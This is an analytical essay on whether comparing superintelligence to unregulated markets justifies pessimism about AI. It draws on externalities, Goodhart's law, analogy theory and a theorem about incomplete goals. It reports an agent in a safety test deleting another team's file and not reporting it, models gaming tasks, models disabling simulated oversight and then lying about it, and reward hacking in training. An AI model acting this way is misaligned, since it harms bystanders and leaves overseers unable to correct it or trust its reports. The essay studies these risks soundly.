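# Superintelligence and unregulated markets: does the comparison justify pessimism about AI?

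## Superintelligence, markets and losing control of them

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence sometimes compare a future superintelligent AI to an unregulated market, because they think both would push the world hard towards a narrow measure of success and neglect whatever the measure leaves out. A factory that burns coal, for example, pays for its coal, machines and labour because somebody owns each of these and charges for it. Nobody owns the clean air, so the factory uses it up for free, which harms the people downwind. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, counts among such harms higher health care bills, a worse life for the home owner near the smokestack and lost business in trades such as tourism.

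A recent safety test by the firm Gray Swan is a small example of the AI side of the comparison. The testers told an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions) to free up space in a file store shared by programming teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). This freed up space but harmed people outside the task. Losing a file is a nuisance, but people fear a far more capable system pursuing a score that leaves out something they cannot do without, such as food or clean water.

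People have drawn opposite lessons from the comparison. Some conclude that markets already show what happens when a powerful process pursues a narrow goal, and that superintelligence would be worse. Others reply that people live with markets and corporations and mostly gain from them, so the fear is misplaced. Both arguments depend on superintelligence being like a market. People often confuse them with a separate claim, that market competition will cause companies to build dangerous AI or hand the economy over to it. That claim could be true even if a superintelligence were nothing like a market.

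### The basic case for AI risk

Superintelligence means an AI system, or a group of them, far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies it by whether the advantage lies in speed, numbers or quality of thought. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of such systems, compares superintelligence, at a minimum, to a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would get through about two hundred years of thinking in a week, though MIRI grants that experiments in the physical world would slow them down.

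Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It could be fast if AI systems become good at improving AI systems and each round of improvement speeds up the next. But a feedback loop can also be slow. Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) that technology already helps people improve technology, and the existence of such a loop is not enough to show that an explosion is coming. The speed of takeoff matters because it determines how long people have to find and correct mistakes.

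A system is aligned if it pursues what the people affected by it want, and misaligned if it doesn't. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower sense, in which a system is aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends. In the paper, that party is usually the developer. The coal-burning factory does what its owners intend, so it is aligned with them in the narrow sense, but it is misaligned in the broader sense because its neighbours don't want to breathe its smoke.

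The basic case for AI risk has four steps. The first is that capable systems will pursue goals, meaning that they will keep adjusting their actions until a certain result comes about, as the chess program Stockfish does when an opponent blocks its plan. This doesn't require desire or feeling. MIRI argues that long, difficult tasks demand this kind of persistence, and that companies want AI for such tasks. Grace doubts that this creates demand for fully goal-directed systems. A machine with a huge stock of fixed responses could tidy a house reliably without searching for strange new ways to do it, and buyers who dislike surprises may well prefer it.

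The next step in the argument is that the goals will be somewhat wrong. Developers train a modern AI model on examples and feedback and then look at how it behaves, rather than writing a goal into it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence published in February 2026, describes two ways this can go wrong. The feedback may reward a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators without making the answers more correct. The model may also draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Neither example shows how far off the goals of a superintelligence would be. Grace treats this as a question of degree, since people's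 values also differ from one another, and thinks a system that learned human values as well as image generators learn human faces might be close enough.

The next claim is that these systems will be able to outcompete people, either quickly, through new technology and strategy, or gradually, as they gather money and influence. MIRI uses the example of chess, where even the best players lose to a program on a laptop. But chess is a closed game, and Grace lists things other than intelligence that bring power outside it, including money, allies and evident trustworthiness. Clever people do not generally rule the rest. It is hard to know how reassuring this is, because most of Grace's evidence compares people with one another, and the gap between people and these systems is supposed to be much larger.

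If all of that holds, the outcome may be very bad even without malice, because energy, land and water are useful for almost any goal and people need them to live. The sources disagree on how likely this is. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively. Grace considers the risk a reasonable concern but does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, rejects the idea of a fixed probability, arguing that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it.

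As of December 2026, no released system meets the definition of superintelligence. In *AI #197*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the latest frontier model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, has the intelligence but took steps back on many forms of usefulness. Current models are still very capable. In early December, after unreleased AI models found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, the US government and eight technology companies urged a rapid move to newer standards. AI also already helps to build AI, and Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Models differ widely in how they behave. Faisal reports that in Gray Swan's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra gamed its task in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8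 Flash in 62.8%. The low figure is encouraging, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models now regularly recognise test prompts as tests, so good behaviour in a test may not predict how they behave elsewhere.

### Markets, corporations and capitalism

A market is a system in which many buyers and sellers trade at prices that no one of them sets for everyone. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of firms use less of it without anyone telling them why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013), one of the main arguments for markets is that prices pass on information about what people want, and so direct goods to where people want them most, without a central plan.

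In everyday speech "the market" can mean a single corporation, the price system or capitalism as a whole. A corporation is a legally recognised organisation that acts within markets. It is typically a hierarchy in which managers give orders, whereas the price system has no managers. Capitalism is broader than either. It is an economic order defined by the private ownership of capital, and it typically brings pressure to find profitable investments. Markets could in principle exist under other forms of ownership, a possibility long debated under the name "market socialism".

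The difference matters in the case of the factory because the corporation that owns it can decide to fit a filter to the chimney, whereas no one makes decisions for the price system. If rival factories do without filters, their goods will be cheaper. Anyone who compares "the market" with a superintelligence needs to say whether they mean a corporation, whose board can change its mind, or the price system, which has no board.

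The smoke is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a trade and so is missing from its price. Externalities can also be good, as when a company's research adds to knowledge that other people use without paying for it. With smoke, Helbling explains, the factory's private costs are lower than the costs to society, so it produces more than it would if its owners had to pay the full cost.

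Bargaining can sometimes remove an externality. A landlord next door can pay the factory to pollute less and then raise the rents on the cleaner building. Both gain if the payment is smaller than the extra rent and larger than the factory's lost profit. The economist Ronald Coase discussed such bargains in 1960. They require clear property rights, cheap negotiation and good information on both sides, conditions that a million city dwellers are unlikely to meet with every factory in town. When bargaining fails, the result is a market failure, a case in which free exchange leaves people worse off than some feasible alternative would. Economists have proved that competitive markets are efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing, but only by assuming that trades don't affect third parties, that everyone has equal access to information and that nobody has one-sided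 bargaining power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the proof's strict conditions never hold in practice.

A market with no rules is not realistic either. Trade on any scale needs someone to enforce property rights and contracts, and even most libertarian thinkers accept a minimal state to do this. The choice of rules also helps determine which markets exist. In most countries, people cannot sell themselves into slavery because no court would enforce the contract. The German economists of the Freiburg School held that markets stay competitive only under laws against cartels and monopolies. "Unregulated" is therefore a matter of degree. For the comparison with AI, it describes a market where property rights and contracts are enforced but there are few or no rules against harming outsiders. The coal factory operates in such a market if the law protects its machines from theft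 but doesn't stop it from polluting its neighbours' air.

### How people lose control

Rules only help with a process that people can still steer. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer stop or redirect a process even when most of them want to. Definitions in AI policy tend to be narrower. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That wording does not apply to markets, which have no shutdown command. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, and Chin, Chiodo and colleagues think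 the potential for that has existed for a long time.

It matters where control fails. Writing on AI gives most attention to cases where nobody can stop the process, as with a truck whose brakes have failed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes AI systems that actively undermine control measures in pursuit of their own goals. There is some laboratory evidence of this. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it when confronted. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of such behaviour and related abilities, and rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible". They were grading the quality of the evidence, so the rating does not mean that the probability is low. None of the studies did well on whether its findings would hold in real use, and all of them tested systems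 from mid-2025 or earlier, so the rating is a poor guide to the models of December 2026.

People may also be able to stop a process but not notice in time that they should. Chin and colleagues imagine a bus company that cuts routes based on data from its own app, and so overlooks elderly passengers who do not use the app. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes loss of control as "passive" when people delegate important decisions to AI systems whose decision-making is too opaque, fast or complex for meaningful oversight. This can happen without any system resisting human control. Uuk and colleagues left such cases out of their review, which limits its use in a comparison with markets, where harm often builds up through many ordinary decisions that nobody is watching as a whole.

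The remaining possibility is that everybody can see the harm but they cannot agree to stop it. Chin and colleagues also give the example of a deadlocked parliament, which still exists but can no longer set goals. Greenhouse gases are the largest example from markets. Operators can switch off any single power station, but the whole world shares the benefit of lower emissions while particular people and firms would bear the cost of cutting them, and a global agreement is very hard to enforce. In 2010, Helbling called this the most pressing and complex externality problem of the day. AI developers could end up in the same position, each able to halt its own work but unwilling to halt alone. MIRI points out that a cautious project that stops does nothing to prevent incautious ones from going ahead. Anthropic's 14-day wait, for instance, does not bind any other company.

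## How the argument from markets to pessimism works

People usually make the argument from markets to pessimism about AI in a sentence or two and skip several steps. In full, it has four premises:

1. Unregulated markets damage things that people value but that profit leaves out.
2. They do so because the strong pursuit of an incomplete goal generally damages whatever the goal leaves out.
3. A superintelligence would pursue its goals more strongly than any market does, and its goals would be no more complete than profit is.
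4. The things that have kept markets tolerable would be missing, or too weak, in the case of a superintelligence.

If all four are true, people should expect an unregulated superintelligence to do more damage than unregulated markets have done.

A goal is incomplete if it gives no weight to something people care about, as profit gives no weight to clean air when polluting is free. Most of the argument depends on the claim that pursuing such a goal *generally* does damage, because only this claim connects factories with AI. Someone could agree that a factory harms its neighbours but blame greedy owners or officials who took bribes. If that were the whole explanation, we could learn nothing from the factory about a machine that was neither greedy nor corrupt.

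For the argument to work, a superintelligence has to resemble a market both in how strongly it pursues its goal and in how much that goal leaves out. A system that pursued its goal far more strongly than the factory's owners do could still be harmless if the goal took account of everyone's lungs. Laws, courts, disgusted customers and employees who refuse orders have limited what factories do. If they could limit a superintelligence just as well, the argument would show only that AI needs rules, as factories do.

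The argument uses markets as evidence for a general rule about incomplete goals. Someone who already accepts that rule, perhaps because of experiments with AI, doesn't need the comparison, and the basic case for AI risk doesn't mention markets. If the comparison fails, pessimists lose a piece of evidence but not their whole case.

### Early versions of the comparison

The comparison is older than modern AI. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, the mathematician Norbert Wiener described government bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations as "machines of flesh and blood". He warned that people who hand their decisions to any machine, of flesh or metal, will not get the right answers unless they ask the right questions, and he recalled fairy tales in which a careless wish comes true. Wiener also disliked the American habit of valuing things by their market price.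 But his warning applied to any organisation with a badly chosen task, including armies and laboratories, which don't seek profit.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener also gave an early reason to think that machines would be harder to correct than factories. He pointed out that machines work so fast that people may not understand what one is doing until long after it has finished. People are free to criticise it, but their criticism comes too late, whereas the factory's neighbours have years to complain.

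In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell (2019), a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, starts with the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Companies design them to maximise clicks. Russell argues that the algorithms learned to change people's tastes rather than cater to them, because people with more extreme politics click more predictably. He then asks the reader to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do. But the companies earned money from the clicks, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm came from the algorithms and how much from the market.

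Russell has also compared AI with a whole industry. The NZ Herald quotes him describing the fossil fuel industry as "a machine that has human components but functions as a machine". On his account, society gave the industry a fixed objective, profit, and the industry "has outwitted the rest of the human race". Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, makes the strong general claim that a highly competent machine is enough for catastrophe if people cannot completely specify what they want. He defines an agent as anything that perceives and acts, which includes corporations, nations and thermostats. A definition this broad cannot by itself show that corporations and superintelligent machines are dangerous in the same way.

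Some writers add other precedents. In China in 2008, inspectors used nitrogen as a proxy for the protein in milk, so suppliers watered the milk down and added melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen. The milk passed the test, and infants died. Soviet factories had production targets instead of profits, and when planners set the targets by weight, factories made goods heavier than anyone needed. The Soviet case helps the pessimist because it suggests that incomplete goals cause trouble outside markets too. The Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire, another common example, supports a different point, that a small group with advantages in weapons and strategy can overpower a large one. A list of disasters, however long, also can't show how often people pursue an incomplete goal without terrible results.

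### When an analogy counts as evidence

In an argument from analogy, we infer that two things that are alike in known ways are probably alike in another. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, like the Earth, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they had living creatures too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) analyses such arguments with terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes and a table from the philosopher Mary Hesse. The known similarities are the positive analogy, and the known differences are the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of facts about the familiar case that may or may not have a counterpart in the other. Life on Earth was part of Reid's neutral analogy, since he did not know whether the other planets had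 any. The damage done by markets is in the same position, because no superintelligence exists yet. A simple version of the table for markets and AI might look like this:

| | Unregulated market | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Firms pursue profit, which leaves out harm to outsiders | Developers train AI on measurable scores, which leave out some of what people care about |
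| Negative analogy | Runs on people, who need air, food and water | Runs on computers, which don't |
| Negative analogy | Has no central plan | Could follow a single plan |
| Neutral analogy | Does serious damage when nobody adds rules | Unknown |

Many similarities have nothing to do with the conclusion, so counting the entries does not show how strong the argument is. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, in which "has the same colour as", among swans, follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as", among lines. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but the shared logic is no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so.

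Differences can also mislead, because a difference between the two things being compared sometimes makes the conclusion more likely. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which is some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago and therefore less like Antarctica, but the warmth made life more likely. Similarly, a superintelligence is less like a market because computers don't need clean air, while owners and workers do, but this difference makes the pessimist's conclusion more likely.

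Hesse required a causal link within the familiar case, and no known difference between the two cases in anything essential to the familiar one. Physicists had once used the flow of fluids as a model for heat, but Hesse held that the analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. The philosopher Paul Bartha thinks that what counts as essential depends on the argument. He asks for a clear connection, in the familiar case, between the shared features and the feature the argument carries over, and for no difference that would break this connection in the new case.

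Economists understand the connection well in markets. The factory's smoke does harm because its cost is missing from the owners' goal, the owners respond strongly to profit, and nobody else makes them pay for the damage. A difference between markets and AI would be critical if it removed any of these conditions. The most promising candidate concerns the missing cost. Profit is a single number, whereas AI models learn from a vast amount of human writing and may pick up much of what people value. Grace raised this possibility with the example of image generators and faces. If a superintelligence learned those values well enough, the comparison would fail on its most important point.

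Even if the analogy passed Bartha's tests, that would not make its conclusion probable. The encyclopedia distinguishes between saying that an idea deserves investigation and saying that it has a certain probability, and many good analogies support only the weaker claim. The comparison with markets may give people a reason to take the danger of superintelligence seriously, but it doesn't establish how probable that danger is, so "expect worse" needs further support.

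### From learning machines to the economy

LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, apply this scheme in the opposite direction, taking machine learning as the familiar case and drawing a conclusion about the economy. They argue that both kinds of system adapt and optimise for a reward within limits. In both, someone also has to get another person or a machine to do what they want. An employer cannot write a contract that covers everything that might happen at work, just as an AI developer cannot write a reward that covers every situation.

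LaCroix and Bengio's argument about limits is the part most useful to a pessimist. Suppose that the coal factory makes £30 on every tonne it burns, that its furnaces can handle 150 tonnes a day, and that the law allows 100. To maximise profit, the owners will burn exactly 100. If the safe amount was 90, the lawmakers' mistake leads to ten tonnes too many every day. LaCroix and Bengio propose testing whether a company is at such a limit by asking whether it could make more money if the law disappeared. They treat corporate lobbying against regulation as strong evidence that it often could.

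The result holds for simple problems like this one but, as LaCroix and Bengio acknowledge, not for all problems. If each extra tonne brings in less than the one before, and the daily profit is, for example, 30*x* − 0.2*x*², the owners make the most profit at 75 tonnes and the legal limit makes no difference. So a strong optimiser (any process that reliably pushes the world towards outcomes that score high on some measure) does not always end up at the edge of what the rules permit. LaCroix and Bengio do think the danger grows with power, because a system with more possible actions needs more rules to keep it within bounds, perhaps exponentially more, and people could make a mistake in any of them.

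LaCroix and Bengio draw a lesson from AI about how to write laws for the economy. Computers became much better at recognising images and translating when developers let them learn from examples instead of giving them explicit rules. LaCroix and Bengio think it plausible that companies, too, would behave better under broad principles that judges interpret than under detailed rules full of loopholes. They concede that enforcing such principles takes human judgement. They also say they have not listed any negative analogy, which leaves Bartha's demand for no critical difference unmet. One difference that looks serious is that a translation program learns from millions of examples on which people largely agree, while courts see far fewer cases and people dispute the right answers.

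LaCroix and Bengio also draw on work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who argue that incomplete contracts work between people because law and culture fill the gaps. A gardener whose contract says only "clear the weeds quickly" knows not to use a poison that would kill the neighbour's cat. An AI system that ignored such unwritten rules would lack one of the things that keep markets tolerable. Current models have learned many of these rules but don't always follow them, as when an agent in Gray Swan's test deleted another team's file.

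### Two claims that don't need the analogy

People often support the comparison with evidence for a different claim, such as that competition will lead companies to build unsafe AI. That claim is about the companies, and it would make sense for any dangerous product. Drug companies in a race might sell a medicine before testing it properly, but this would not show that the medicine resembles a market. Russell doubts that the market will sort good AI systems from bad ones, partly because of externalities, and this too could be true whatever a superintelligence turned out to be like. Conversely, a government laboratory with no rivals could build a superintelligence that pursued an incomplete goal, and the analogy might then hold without any competition.

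A separate claim is that AI will make the economy itself harder to steer, even if no AI system is misaligned, a worry that some researchers call gradual disempowerment. Suppose the factory's owners replace all their workers with AI systems that do exactly what they are told. A worker could refuse to dump waste in the river or could call a newspaper, but the AI systems would do neither, so the neighbours would lose a source of protection.

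### Must people who distrust markets distrust AI?

Distrusting unregulated markets while welcoming unregulated AI is inconsistent only if the reason for distrusting markets also applies to AI. If the reason is that the strong pursuit of profit damages whatever profit leaves out, it also applies to an AI system with an incomplete goal, and anyone who wants to exempt AI needs to name a relevant difference. But someone who objects only that markets make the rich richer, or that some things, such as votes or kidneys, should not be for sale, could welcome a superintelligence without contradiction.

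People who trust markets need not trust AI either. Many people trust markets because buyers can walk away, rivals keep each other in check, and no single participant is in charge. None of these is a reason to trust a single system that is more capable than everyone else. Someone who values markets because they spread power may have more reason than most to fear a superintelligence that concentrates it.

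The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar charge of inconsistency in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. In a post on the economics site Econlib (2016), Caplan listed industrialisation, population growth, computers, nuclear physics and immigration as forces that had done wonders "so far", and noted that anyone can imagine each of them ending in disaster. He recommended starting from the base rate, or how often such disasters have happened, and giving heavy weight to centuries of success. He also suggested checking how long people had been predicting doom from each force, since he saw a long record of false alarms as a sign of paranoia. He called anyone who feared only some of these disasters "selectively morbid" and said they owed an explanation.

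Caplan himself was at least consistent. Ten years earlier, on Econlib (2006), he had doubted both the disasters that libertarians feared, such as hyperinflation, and those that people used to justify more government.

Yudkowsky answered by asking which part of the case for AI risk Caplan denied. He summarised the case as the claim that very capable systems could pursue almost any goal, harm people without hating them and gain abilities very quickly. He granted that technology had gone well for a long time but called this a surface generalisation. If astronomers saw an asteroid heading for the Earth, nobody would expect gravity to change to keep living standards rising. Gravity is the deeper generalisation, so it takes precedence. Yudkowsky said that he feared AI and not the other items on Caplan's list because AI was the only one for which he had a causal model with disaster as the default.

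This is the right kind of answer to a charge of inconsistency because it identifies a difference between the two cases, but it doesn't show that the model is correct. Thomas Malthus also had a causal model, in which population would always outgrow the food supply, and the two centuries after he published it went very differently. People trust predictions about asteroids because astronomers have repeatedly tested the laws of gravity. Nobody has been able to test Yudkowsky's model on a superintelligence, and he accepted that many people would not find it as crisp as gravity.

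The base rate is weak evidence too. A reader of Econlib objected that nobody had the technology to wipe out humanity until about ten generations ago, so most of history offers little evidence about whether people can handle such technology safely. The record of markets is limited in the same way, because it includes no participant far more capable than all the others.

In his reply, Caplan (2016) conceded that AI systems are not automatically nice and that they could harm people in pursuit of some unrelated goal. He disagreed that they were likely to gain abilities rapidly, and said he would be grateful to see self-driving cars within ten years. Ten years later, driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities. He also thought "not automatically nice" was a weak reason to worry, since humans aren't automatically nice either. He did find it plausible that governments would build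 dangerous AI on purpose, but this scared him no more than the bad governments that already exist.

Their disagreement was therefore about how far and how fast AI would surpass people, and how likely it was to be dangerous by accident. Neither needed a view about markets to argue about this. Caplan's comparison of AI with people and governments is reassuring only while people and governments are roughly as capable as AI. A bad government depends on soldiers and taxpayers, and it has rivals of similar ability.

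### Why people of opposite politics draw opposite conclusions

People's existing views of markets tend to shape what they conclude from the comparison. A critic of capitalism sees the damage done by oil companies as a good example of what happens when something powerful pursues a narrow goal, and expects the same of AI. Someone who thinks markets have mostly enriched people can argue that if pursuing narrow goals were generally disastrous, markets would have been a disaster, and since they weren't, the general rule must be wrong. Both reason correctly from their beliefs about markets. Ted Chiang and Grace have each used the comparison against the fear of AI. Chiang, a writer, sees the fear of superintelligence as a projection of capitalism, while Grace notes that people already live alongside powerful corporations.

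People also disagree about whom to blame. The World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’* reports Russell as saying that people have called corporations "profit-maximising algorithms", but that it is silly to blame corporations because "we're the ones who wrote the rules". The movement already thinks the rules are bad and wants to abolish markets altogether. Caplan points to governments instead. In a remark that another Econlib writer quoted and questioned, he called AI "no more scary than the human beings behind it", and his example of a frightening case was AI in the hands of North Korea.

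People who think markets work well under good laws can take a position between the two. They can accept that an unregulated market is dangerous without wanting to abolish markets, and can take the same view of AI. Russell's comparison fits this position, since economists' usual answer to the coal factory's smoke is to tax it, which puts the missing cost back into the owners' goal. But a legislature can raise a smoke tax that proves too low. If a superintelligence could prevent people from changing its goal, they would have to get the goal right before they switched it on.

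## Why profit and AI objectives can both work against people

The pessimist's first two premises are that unregulated markets damage things that profit doesn't account for, and that this follows from a general rule about incomplete goals. Economists know a lot about this damage, partly because they have worked out when pursuing profit causes none.

### When the pursuit of profit serves people

In the 1950s, economists proved that competitive markets are efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. This result, the first welfare theorem, assumes that markets are complete and perfectly competitive. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) spell out these conditions in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. Markets are complete if people can trade everything they care about, including future goods and effects on third parties. A factory would then have to buy the right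 to pollute from the people who breathe its smoke. Competition is perfect if trading costs nothing, everybody knows the relevant facts and nobody has market power (the ability to set prices).

Suppose bread sells for £2 a loaf. Bakers keep baking until one more loaf would cost them £2 to make, and customers keep buying until one more loaf is worth less than £2 to them. The bakers therefore make every loaf that is worth more than it costs, and no others, even if none of them cares about other people.

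If a town has only one baker, she can charge £4 for a loaf, and people who would happily have paid £3 go without. If she mixes chalk into the flour and customers can't tell, they pay for bread that is worth less than they think. If smoke from her oven makes the neighbours cough, the price of her bread doesn't include that harm. The baker wants profit in all three cases, but she also wants it when the market works well, so wanting profit is not enough to cause harm. It causes harm when something stops the profitable choice from also being good for people.

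Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call the theorem a form of alignment because it describes selfish decisions that together maximize a measure of social welfare. But that measure weights people by what they own at the start, so a poor person counts for little. A second welfare theorem partly answers this, because it shows that society can reach any distribution it prefers by redistributing property first and then letting people trade. The first theorem also takes people's wants as given. The essay *A market is a neural network* describes markets as a search for whatever people will pay for, which has included food and clothing but also opium, tobacco and feeds that never stop scrolling. Even a perfect market would be aligned with what people choose to buy, which is not always good for them.

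Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, adds a condition for economies where AI systems trade on people's behalf. The proof holds there only if prices, or rules that stand in for prices, account for any gap between what an AI system pursues and what is good for its owner.

### A firm that becomes more powerful

Suppose a firm sells *q* units at £10 each. Making them costs £*q*²/(2*k*), so each extra unit costs more than the last. The number *k* is the firm's productive power, and a higher *k* makes any given output cheaper to produce. The firm's profit is 10*q* − *q*²/(2*k*). Each unit also does £6 of harm to the neighbours, but this harm has no price, so the firm doesn't pay for it.

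One more unit adds about 10 − *q*/*k* to profit. The owners expand until this reaches zero, at *q* = 10*k*, where they earn 50*k*. The neighbours lose 60*k*, so society loses 10*k* overall. If the owners counted the harm, one more unit would be worth only 4 − *q*/*k*, and they would stop at *q* = 4*k*. Profit would then be 32*k*, harm 24*k*, and society would gain 8*k*. A tax of £6 per unit would make them stop there, because their profit after tax would be 4*q* − *q*²/(2*k*), which is highest at 4*k*. The tax is not a loss to society, since the government can spend the money.

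Now suppose that better machines raise *k* from 1 to 10.

| | Output | Profit before tax | Harm | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1, no tax | 10 | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| *k* = 10, no tax | 100 | 500 | 600 | −100 |
| *k* = 1, tax of 6 | 4 | 32 | 24 | 8 |
| *k* = 10, tax of 6 | 40 | 320 | 240 | 80 |

Without the tax, the loss grows from 10 to 100 although the owners' goal has not changed. With the tax, the same machines raise the gain from 8 to 80. This supports the pessimist's view that more power makes an incomplete goal more dangerous, and also shows how much good the same power can do once somebody corrects the goal.

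The result depends on the size of the harm, though. If each unit did £3 of harm instead of £6, the untaxed firm would still make 10*k* units, but society would gain 20*k*. Raising *k* from 1 to 10 would give the neighbours ten times as much smoke, but it would also raise society's net gain from £20 to £200. Pursuing an incomplete goal can therefore damage what the goal leaves out and still do more good than harm overall. People who think markets have mostly been good for humanity can accept the economics of externalities and still believe that most firms are like this one.

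They should be less comfortable if harm grows faster than output, as it may when a river can absorb a little waste but not a lot. Suppose the total harm is *q*²/20. At *k* = 1 the untaxed firm earns 50 and does 5 of harm. At *k* = 10 it earns 500 and does 500 of harm, and at *k* = 20 it earns 1,000 and does 2,000. Anyone who judged the firm by its early record would badly underestimate the harm it would do with more power.

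### Goodhart's law

Profit is one of many proxies. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Keith Hoskin later reworded this and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). The familiar version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

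*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four ways this can happen, drawing on work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. One of its examples is a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Tall people do tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidate is rarely the most skilled ("regressional" Goodhart). Among the very tallest people, the relationship may break down altogether, because some owe their height to an illness and can hardly run ("extremal"). A coach might put the players in thick-soled shoes, which raises their measured height without improving their play ("causal"). Candidates who know the rule will stand on tiptoe ("adversarial"), much as Chinese milk suppliers added melamine to pass a protein test.

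The extremal kind matters most for the comparison with superintelligence, because it may appear only under strong optimisation, and with little warning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how it arises in AI training. Early on, higher-scoring answers are better. Harder training pushes the model towards unusual answers that were rare in the scoring system's own training, and the score for these depends on superficial features. In a small experiment on legal reasoning, reported in *Better Call Reward* (2026), the score rose during training but the answers did not become more correct. The model had learned to write long, jargon-filled answers that reached no conclusion, because the scoring did not penalise it for failing to answer.

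Those answers were useless to a client, but optimising a flawed measure can also produce harmful results. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. If a company hires whoever has the highest exam mark, and marks are never wrong by more than a few points, the person hired will be good, even if not quite the best. But if a clerk occasionally adds a thousand points by mistake, the top of a long enough list will consist almost entirely of people whose marks the clerk got wrong, and a longer list makes the problem worse. When large errors are common enough, optimising the measure harder can cause harm. Goodhart's law is therefore not strictly a law, because a good measure with only small errors can remain useful even when it is heavily optimised.

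Some evidence suggests that when AI systems pursue a proxy, they often work against the true objective. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a 2022 finding by Alexander Pan and colleagues that more capable agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true objective than less capable ones. The untaxed firm follows the same pattern, with its profits and net harm rising together.

### A theorem about incomplete goals

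Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when pursuing an incomplete goal must lead to a bad outcome. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. People instruct a robot to improve the world, but the goal they give it covers only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step until it can't improve any further on that goal.

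Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of four quantities: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Because attention is limited, the squares of these quantities can't add up to more than 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designers include only these two in the system's goal.

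Suppose, to add some numbers, that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The system raises revenue and engagement by taking attention away from diversity and well-being. At first this works as the designers hoped, and the total climbs to 20, when all four attributes stand at 5. But the system is scored only on revenue and engagement, which add up to 10 at that point and can reach about 14, so it continues until diversity and well-being hit their floor, which I assume is zero. The total is then about 14, lower than the original 16.

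This can be shown to happen to every omitted attribute. Suppose the robot has settled on a final state in which some omitted attribute is still above its floor. It could lower that attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that the goal includes, and get a higher score, so the state wasn't final. Diversity and well-being decline only because they use resources the robot can put to other uses, so it needs no hostility towards them.

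Reaching the floor may not be a disaster, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give two exact conditions under which it is. The first is compactness, a mathematical property which here means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. This holds, for example, when each further gain in an attribute is worth less and less relative to the resources it takes. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. If both hold, every fixed, incomplete goal eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level. Neither a cleverer choice of attributes nor a different optimisation method prevents this.

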